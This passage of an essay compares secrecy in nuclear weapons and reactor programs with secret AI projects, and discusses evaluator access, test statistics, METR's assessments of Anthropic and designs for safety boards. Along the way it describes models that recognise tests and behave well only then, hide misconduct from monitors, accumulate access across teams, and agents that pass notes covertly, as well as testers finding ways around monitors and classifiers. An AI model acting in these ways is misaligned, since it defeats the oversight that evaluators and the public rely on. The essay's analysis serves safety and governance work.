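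Kokotajlo also has an ethical objection that applies even if the system works as intended. A small group that controlled an obedient superhuman AI could use it to take over the government, or be tempted into lesser abuses, such as using it to avoid trial for earlier recklessness.

### How AI differs from uranium

Segrè recognized the danger of the bottle at Oak Ridge at a glance because physicists already knew that water slows neutrons. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes a model's goals. AI Futures Project points out that new rockets still blow up, even though engineers can calculate a flight path from known laws. Before the first atomic test, physicists who feared that it might ignite the atmosphere could at least calculate the risk. Kokotajlo expects equally grave disputes about AGI, with "fewer calculations and more speculation."

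Compartments are more dangerous when the causes of a hazard are poorly understood, because officials can hardly decide who needs which fact. Opening the compartments is also less useful then, because a person who had every fact about a model might still not recognize what those facts meant.

AI projects also change faster than weapons plants did. The RBMK's designers had more than two years after the 1983 rod tests to follow up their warning. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Gossip filled some information gaps in older secret programs, but it may be too slow to do so in AI projects.

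Speed also helps AI developers fix problems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, whereas replacing a reactor's control rods takes far longer. AI developers keep far more written records than any wartime plant could, so they can search them later for connections that nobody noticed at the time. The search may fail, as Anthropic's first one did. Chan told Gioino that the AI tools investigators used on the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable."

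The largest difference between AI models and uranium is that models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. One sort of compartment can therefore make an AI project safer. Trainers should not use the evaluators' tests, because a test loses its value once the model has trained on it. Amodei made a similar point about internals in 2023, when he said that developers should never train a model on the readings they use to inspect it. Evaluators, however, need to see the training data. A rule designed to stop spies could easily produce the opposite arrangement, because it guards training methods most closely, which evaluators need to see.

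Compartments may also restrain employees better than they restrain the models employees use. A model that works for several teams could read more of their documents than any one team member can. Stix and colleagues warn that a system covertly pursuing its own aims could accumulate access while it automates a company's research. According to Gioino, OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face. If a project strictly divides knowledge among its people, its model could have access to more information about its own supervision than any of its supervisors has.

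## Testing a secret AI model with limited access

An evaluator inside a secret AI project has to judge whether a model is dangerous, but other people decide how much of it she may examine. If they apply the need-to-know rule strictly, they may give her only black-box access, which means she can send the model inputs and read its outputs.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that outside auditors of advanced models needed more than the black-box access they mostly had, which let them only query a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, which also opens the model's weights and internal activity, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study how it works and train it further. They also wanted auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. They asked auditors to publish what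 access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret an audit that found no problems.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also says black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

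| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer | Why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Will the model explain how to make a pathogen if a user asks in these ways? | Does it refuse only because it recognizes a test? | A model that always refuses would give the same answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Can brief training bring out an ability the model did not show? | Would the original model use that ability? | The training has changed the model |
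| Weights and internal activity | Does the model's activity differ between tests and real work? | Did training reward the model for fooling the detector? | The weights do not record which rewards shaped them |
| Documents and staff | Did training include tasks like the evaluator's tests? | What would the model do in a situation nobody has tried? | Staff can report only what they noticed |

### A thousand clean trials

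Suppose the evaluator has black-box access to one checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and sees no dangerous behavior in 1,000 trials. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing nothing in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

She wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

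p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, it gives an upper 95 percent bound of about 0.3 percent per trial.

If the model carries out 100,000 tasks a day for the project's staff, a rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 300 dangerous acts a day. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a dangerous act.

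The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the model's real work. If she ran 50 prompts 20 times each, and the danger depends almost entirely on the prompt, she has closer to 50 independent trials than 1,000, and the bound is about 6 percent. If the danger appears only after the model has worked alone for two days, and her longest trial took an hour, she has learned nothing about it.

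Suppose the model recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 100 trials show what it does when it believes the situation is real, so it could misbehave in up to 3 percent of such situations. If it recognizes every test, the trials put no limit on that rate. The evaluator can't tell from clean answers alone how many tests the model recognized.

An evaluator would do better with access to the model's written reasoning, which might contain signs that it has recognized a test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including this raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a model can recognize a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

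Even if a tester's bound is sound, it applies only to the checkpoint she tested. When a company releases a new version to customers, testers have an obvious time to test again. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without any comparable point for retesting.

### Fine-tuning and internal activity

Fine-tuning helps an evaluator learn whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or just didn't show it. Suppose a model fails 50 hacking exercises. The evaluator trains it on 100 solved examples, and it then passes 40 of 50 new exercises. The model probably had most of the ability already, because 100 examples could hardly have taught it hacking from scratch. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the model had been holding back or she had prompted it poorly. If the model had kept failing, the result would have been harder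 to interpret, because she might have trained it badly.

The same experiment is useful to the project's security officers. A thief who stole the weights could also fine-tune the model, for instance to remove its refusals, so testing the altered model gives a better idea of what the thief would have than testing the original.

An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can look for a pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. If the pattern is present in nearly all of her 1,000 trials but rare in real work, her bound means little. She can also suppress the pattern, repeat the trials and see whether the behavior changes. But she builds her detector from examples, so it may respond to something else the examples share, such as an artificial writing style. Suppressing the pattern might also damage the model in other ways, so a change in behavior does not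 prove that the model had been pretending.

### Records and the people who keep them

A developer's records can reveal errors in its safety case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

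METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence Anthropic had presented. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do this research, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR could see from the records that the argument was weak, but it had to test the model to assess whether the conclusion was true.

Records also let an evaluator compare a developer's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible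 but not very informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

To learn whether the safeguards around a model work, someone has to attack them, because examining the model and the records is not enough. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

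### METR at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. In 2025, for a review of the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, METR read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and a workspace.

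Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic hopes that evaluators will come to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

METR had already begun a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took eleven weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. By Brinsa's account,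 METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had internal data on models it could not try, almost the reverse of a black-box tester's position.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Internal scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

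The interviews were also useful. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more. Brinsa also describes informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR gave the polls little weight. An employee can work much faster and still have to wait for a training run.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could describe the redactions in general terms and say where they mattered, but some were hard to describe even generally without revealing what had been removed.

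The British Parliament has not obtained the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for it, and on 4 December White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His distinction is sound. White's reason was that rivals might learn from the material, so Anthropic would need to explain why it expects the committee to leak it.

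### Who may publish, redact or delay

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Who decides the conclusions? | What can the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | METR | Any non-public evidence it does not approve for release |
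| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | METR | Any non-public information, but METR may say so and say whether it mattered |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | METR | Some sensitive details |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The assessors | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay |

Companies in the pilot had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also gave each company a private report. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also has no veto over what the six independent evaluators publish.

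A company that cannot change a report's conclusion can still make it unconvincing by removing the evidence. METR's right to disclose such removals is therefore valuable. Readers of the November assessment know that the published argument is weaker than the one that persuaded METR. Without that disclosure, they would assume the remaining evidence was all there was.

Delay can matter as much as redaction when models change every few months. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay, for example, a warning about an internal model might appear after the company had used that model to build the next one.

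Each of OpenAI's assessors also works within an agreed scope, so they could miss a danger that falls between two scopes unless their agreements let them share findings.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if the public has to rely on an evaluator's private judgment, researchers cannot develop the standards that would make such judgments trustworthy. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that the whole profession accepts, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a test of a model's values may only mean that training taught the model to pass.

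### Reporting on models in internal use

One response is to agree in advance on what companies should report about the models they use internally. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. Companies would be asked, for instance, whether the models usually run without human direction for minutes or days, what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether staff have deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors.

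One proposal is to publish only summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. This would protect most commercial secrets, and a short delay in publishing would protect some others. Its proponents admit that even summaries could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that read them, get around those safeguards.

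Stix and colleagues want a company to write up a model's abilities, test results and safety measures before staff start using it, and to share the document with government agencies and cleared employees. They would also limit who may use the model, according to need and perhaps security clearance. This restricts use of a dangerous tool rather than knowledge about it, so a project could adopt the limit without keeping its safety staff ignorant.

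California's law, one of those Kwon and Casper reviewed in January 2026, requires developers to send regulators confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. It doesn't require them to send the underlying test data, and it provides no independent way to check the summaries. A proposed federal law in the same review would have let officials demand code, data and weights. But officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and a model used only inside a company gives no outward sign that it exists.

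### Cleared evaluators in a state project

METR works with companies as an outside organization. An evaluator in a secret state project would be a government employee or contractor, so some of METR's practices would suit her better than others.

She could copy its habit of recording what it did not see. Each report could list the requests that officials refused and the conclusions that depended on them, as the last member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did for Congress in 2026. She could also compare the project's internal estimates with what it told ministers, and ask when each model came into general use among staff. She could do all this without publishing her reports, but somebody outside the project would have to read them.

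Her independence would be harder to arrange. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but a cleared employee may owe both her salary and her clearance to the people whose work she is judging. METR can leave and say publicly that it thinks its access is inadequate, while she might go to prison for saying the same. The November assessment also reached journalists and members of Parliament, who then demanded more, which they could not have done if the report had been classified and they had never heard of it.

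An evaluator testing a secret model would probably also have fewer models to compare. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration in benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer in its main calculation. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An evaluator who saw only one project's scores would not know there was a discrepancy to explain.

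In other respects, a state project could be more open with her than a company is with METR. Anthropic fears that its secrets will reach competitors, but that fear is no reason for a state project to keep secrets from its own staff. Government testers have also done useful work with confidential access. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of the classifiers that block misuse. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

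Cotra's objection is more serious for a state project, because mistakes in the evaluator's methods may last for years if every result is secret. The project could let the evaluator publish the methods without the results, but published tests may end up in a model's training data.

### Theft, secure rooms and staged access

Every evaluator is another person who could leak, and a good one knows secrets from many compartments. In the earlier illustration of leaks, adding six evaluators to the 100 readers of a fact raises its chance of leaking from 9.5 to 10.1 percent. That increase is small, but if the evaluators can read everything, it applies to every fact in the project. One disloyal evaluator could then reveal them all.

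Honest evaluators can also lose secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A spy agency that could not break into an AI developer might well try its evaluator.

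The obvious precaution is to have evaluators test the model on site, in a secure room. Casper and colleagues suggested combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, and such a room could use all three. The evaluator would work on the project's own machines, without an internet connection. She could run any analysis of the weights but could not copy them, and a second person would check whatever she took out of the room. Anthropic does part of this by giving METR's staff company equipment.

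A room like this would not stop her from memorizing a training method. It may also hide what she most needs to find, because a model cut off from the project's ordinary tools and networks could recognize the room as a test. She would also need to study records of the model's real work.

A project could also grant access in stages, starting with the model's outputs and adding more as the stakes rise. This limits the number of people who see everything, and it suits cases where a weak model clearly cannot do much harm. But officials might make the evaluator show why she needs more access before they grant it. An evaluator with 1,000 clean trials has no suspicious result to show them, even though the model may have recognized every trial as a test. It would be safer to set the stages in advance. For example, the evaluator could automatically get access to training records and internal activity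 whenever staff give a model permission to change code or run for more than a day, regardless of earlier test results.

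## How secret programs have let someone see the whole

Officials who grant an evaluator access in stages still decide which parts of the program she sees. Some secret programs have tried to give at least a few people a much wider view. The case against compartments rested on four problems: some hazards take several facts to recognize, need-to-know rules limit people to the facts their tasks require, nobody can tell in advance which facts matter for safety, and informal contact does not supply the missing facts. No rule can change how many facts a hazard takes to recognize, but programs have found ways to address the other three problems.

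### Open discussion behind a fence

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer largely stopped limiting scientists to the facts their own tasks required. In May 1943 the laboratory began a weekly colloquium on its technical work. Seidel credits the idea to Hans Bethe in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Staff with scientific degrees or equivalent training could attend, and those who came regularly got a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems. A chemist did not have to guess which physicist would need his result, because the physicists attended too.

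Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and that people who understood the project would better understand why they had to keep it secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory. Oppenheimer's rule for documents was looser than Groves's and let people read whatever would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily.

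The colloquium could not reveal hazards that arose between Los Alamos and other sites. In May 1943 a review committee found that Los Alamos had learned only by accident of uranium hydride, a compound that then looked promising for a bomb. The laboratory's governing board complained that estimates of when it would receive uranium and plutonium were too vague to plan around, but Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November. The colloquium would not have revealed the danger of the bottle that Segrè saw at Oak Ridge, because the people who handled it worked there and Groves had banned discussion of that site's engineering.

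The compromise also excluded technicians, who handled equipment every day and might have noticed something wrong with it. It still admitted the spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

Even people who heard everything could overlook something important. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr first visited in December 1943, the staff were so busy with production problems that they had neglected the study of fission itself, which left some important predictions unreliable. Bohr's interest led to new experiments that settled many of the open questions. His visits suggest that a program can benefit from someone with wide access and no production deadline, although he was not looking for hazards.

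### Ten people who know everything

A program can also keep its compartments and give a small safety group access to all of them. The group is then responsible for looking for hazards, and it can see all the facts when it judges which ones matter for safety.

In the earlier illustration of leaks, adding ten safety staff to the 100 readers of each fact raises the chance that a given fact leaks from 9.5 to 10.4 percent. The chance that a program with ten strict compartments loses all its secrets rises far more, from about one in 16 billion to about 1 percent. Without the safety staff, that loss would require a leaker in every compartment, but a single disloyal member of the staff could give everything away.

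The benefit can be large too. If each member independently has a one in ten chance of noticing a hazard, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

This holds even for a hazard that takes five facts to recognize, because every member has all five. In the earlier model, giving all 1,000 staff twice as many facts raised the chance of recognizing such a hazard to only 3 percent. But members of a safety group have to read about every part of the program, so each may be much less likely to notice any particular danger. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the group's chance falls to just under 10 percent. Colleagues who share an office and assumptions also tend to miss the same things.

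A group with access to many secrets needs unusually careful controls. At a U.S. House hearing in 2000, Representative Fred Upton described a security breach at Los Alamos involving a nuclear emergency team's hard drives. The drives held information on how to respond to incidents involving American, foreign and improvised nuclear weapons. Twenty-six people had unrestricted access to the vault and could take the drives without leaving a written record. An emergency team has good reason to keep such information in one place, but it could have logged who took the drives.

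One person with a view of the whole project may not be enough. Groves knew more about the whole project than anybody else, but his officers still misjudged the danger of uranium in water. He was also responsible for finishing the bomb quickly. A safety group needs people who understand the physics and whose superiors will not judge them by the schedule.

The group also needs the power to act on what it finds. After the September 2001 attacks, the government set up a center to analyze terrorist threats but barred it from directing operations. The CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security kept their own analytic units, and the 9/11 Commission warned that there were not enough experts to staff them all. It proposed a single center to pool intelligence and plan operations. The center's head would have a say in who ran the agencies' counterterrorism units. The commissioners acknowledged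 that this might concentrate too much power in one place.

### Naval Reactors

The hardest case for critics of secrecy is Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It keeps most of its technical requirements classified and sets its own safety rules, as the weapons plants did. Yet NASA (2003) reported that the program had never had a reactor accident in more than 5,400 reactor-years, the combined running time of all its reactors. By then it had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) says its ships have now steamed more than 179 million miles on nuclear power.

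Much of this evidence comes from the program or its admirers. A Naval Reactors official verified the accuracy of NASA's description, and outsiders cannot check requirements they are not allowed to read. The program publishes some results. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, covered its workplaces in 2025, but all three work for Naval Reactors and its director approved their report. Still, a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide for more than seventy years. When NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons plants, reviewed its own safety management, it left Naval Reactors out because of its "already established and recognized strong safety program."

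Naval Reactors does not rely on whoever has a fact to know who else needs it. In 2003 about 40 people reported directly to the director, and NASA described a demanding schedule.

| Who reports to the director | How and how often |
|---|---|
| Heads of field offices and main contractors | A private conversation at least every two weeks |
| Heads of field offices and their technical assistants | A letter every two weeks |
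| Contractors' general managers | A written report every two weeks |
| Many managers one level below them | A letter every four weeks |
| Captains of nuclear-powered ships | A letter every month during maintenance, every three months in operation |

The writer of each letter must also discuss its subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters. Staff report information even when nobody sees a current problem, so the director's office may receive a relevant fact before anyone recognizes its importance.

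The program deliberately gives its sections overlapping responsibilities. If a pump has a fault, the engineers responsible for the pump, the fluid system and the ship all get involved, and every technical manager concerned must agree to important decisions. Under this rule, somebody who knew how hot the guidance unit ran would have had to approve Ruth Novak's valve.

Managers are supposed to seek out dissent and to examine issues critically even when nobody objects. Since 1996, more than 5,000 people in the program have taken a seminar on the Challenger accident, based partly on Diane Vaughan's book. Engineers write "Why?" documents to explain technical decisions. The program pays its main contractors a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they have less to gain from putting output ahead of safety.

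The program's attitude to blame is less clear. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the program and ran it for 34 years, insisted that one identifiable person should be responsible for anything that went wrong. After the Columbia accident, a later director told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* that the program treated mistakes as opportunities to learn rather than to assign blame. Both principles may work if people expect more trouble for hiding a mistake than for making one.

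Naval Reactors is a strong counterexample to the claim that secrecy makes a program unsafe. It offers less support for keeping insiders ignorant of each other's work, because it seems to keep secrets mainly from outsiders. The program resembles one large compartment, in which information passes freely between headquarters, laboratories, shipyards and crews, and the chief is very well informed.

Other programs could copy the letters more easily than the conditions that make them useful. Naval Reactors has worked on one technology since 1948, with a few main contractors and, in 2003, only 30 to 35 critical suppliers. Its director serves for eight years, and everyone in its management has technical training, including the head of public communications. Houston (2026) says in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did.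 Crews live beside their reactors for two or three years at a time, so they have a strong reason to report faults.

An AI project would have few of these advantages. Its staff would have to judge new models every few months, without decades of experience with similar ones or an established theory of how they behave. The Navy's record also covers only one kind of danger. Separate authorities handle flooding and weapons accidents on submarines. Houston reports that the program has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for disused buildings.

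### Warnings without the secret

A tear line marks where a secret report switches to a version for wider readers, which leaves out sources and methods. A hazard notice can work the same way. The guidance engineer could write a secret page on how his unit works and why it gets hot. Below the tear line, he would state the highest temperature behind the bulkhead and ask anyone with parts nearby to check them. Novak would learn what she needed without learning anything about guidance.

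The engineer could write this without knowing that her valve existed, which partly answers the objection that nobody can tell in advance who will need a fact. But he would still have to realize that the heat might be a problem for somebody. Tear lines can help spread warnings only about dangers that someone has already recognized.

Officials can also cut too much. The version of the August 2001 article on Bin Laden prepared for wider circulation left out the references to hijacking. Chernobyl's staff knew their rule on control rods but not what could happen if they broke it. A useful notice has to name the harm. It would have taken one sentence to add to the rule that shutting down the reactor with too few rods inserted could briefly raise its power.

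Corrections need to stay attached to whatever they correct. American intelligence analysts kept using a fabricator's report on Iraq because the notice discrediting him had gone out separately. Notices also pose a security risk, because an adversary who collected many about heat, weight and vibration might work out what was behind the bulkhead.

In an AI project, the training team could warn monitors that training might have taught a model to hide misconduct, so they should not trust its written reasoning. The monitors could act on this warning without knowing the training method.

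Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent national security warnings to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any government official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. Contractors on an AI project would need the same right, since they might see the danger first.

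### Permission to object

Groves also had an emergency channel. He later testified that anyone on the bomb project who thought something would delay it by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. The duty covered delays, not dangers, and workers who did not know what their plant was for could hardly judge what would cause either.

A formal channel for dissent gives people an authorized alternative to the gossip that secret programs have often depended on. Several American agencies have such channels, but staff often distrust them. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed the channels at six agencies and found few public cases in which dissent had changed anything. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation.

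The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the better processes for handling staff objections. A panel of three reviews each objection, and the objector can appeal. Ideally, the panel members have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command. But a 2012 staff survey described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* found that 15 percent would not use the process, and nearly half doubted that it worked or weren't sure. Staff of a secret program might be even warier, because they could lose their clearances as well as their jobs.

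Cleared employees can lawfully take classified evidence to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, but not to a newspaper. A 1998 law also lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress through their inspector general. The law excludes differences of opinion about policy, and officials could try to dismiss a warning about an AI model on that ground, especially if experts disagreed about the risk. The law might not cover a secret AI project run elsewhere in the government.

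Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a separate law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." AI staff may find such a danger hard to prove before anything has gone wrong. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is unclear whether existing protections cover internal dissent channels.

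California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees of private developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Like the need-to-know rule, this limit rests on the assumption that the people assigned to safety will be the ones who find the danger. An engineer who sees a flaw in a training method might not qualify.

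Whistleblower laws also do little to help someone who has only half the evidence. Novak could report only that she had asked about the heat and a colleague had refused to answer. A program could make such refusals useful by sending every refused request to its safety group, whose members could look at both sides of the bulkhead.

### A secret AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these ideas in her design for a project in which the US government takes over AGI development. She would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. An audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether those rules worked. Another team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each major step.

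She would give the board the same access as on-site contractors. In a heavily compartmentalized project, that might be very little, so the law would have to give board members access to every compartment. If the board and both teams had ten members each and all could read everything, the chance that at least one was a leaker would be about 3 percent in the earlier illustration. The project could reduce this risk by giving access to only a few members of each group.

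Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power used in training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The list's weakness is that somebody has to know in advance which abilities are dangerous. The regular reports would be more useful if they included things that did not yet look like problems, as letters to the head of Naval Reactors did.

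Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for choosing the AI board's members. The president nominates the safety board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But a president can leave seats empty, and the safety board lost its quorum in 2025. An AI board would need a rule for this, such as requiring the project to pause if too few members remained to vote. Qualified, independent members could also be hard to find, since the project might already employ most of the experts.

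The power to stop work would exceed any held by the existing safety board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but can reject. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would have the final say. At planned checkpoints, such as before staff started using a new model, work could continue only if the technical teams presented evidence of safety and a supermajority of the board accepted it.

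A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse the right to stop training. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, but she notes that this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours. A false alarm that delayed training by an hour would usually do little harm. Repeated false alarms could do more by leading managers to ignore later warnings.

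The safety group might also gradually adopt the project's view of the risks. Its members would work in secret with people who believed they were racing a foreign enemy, and few outsiders could challenge their views. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who estimate risks from those who decide whether to accept them. A 1983 National Research Council report favored a clear distinction between these jobs but warned that putting them in separate organizations could hinder communication. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests frequent meetings to prevent this. Naval Reactors instead made safety part of everyone's job, but it had decades to train people for it.

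Long fixed terms, and salaries paid from another agency's budget, would make it easier for members of the safety group to refuse approval. The project's leaders should also have no control over members' clearances, because a director who could revoke a clearance could remove a troublesome member without dismissing her.
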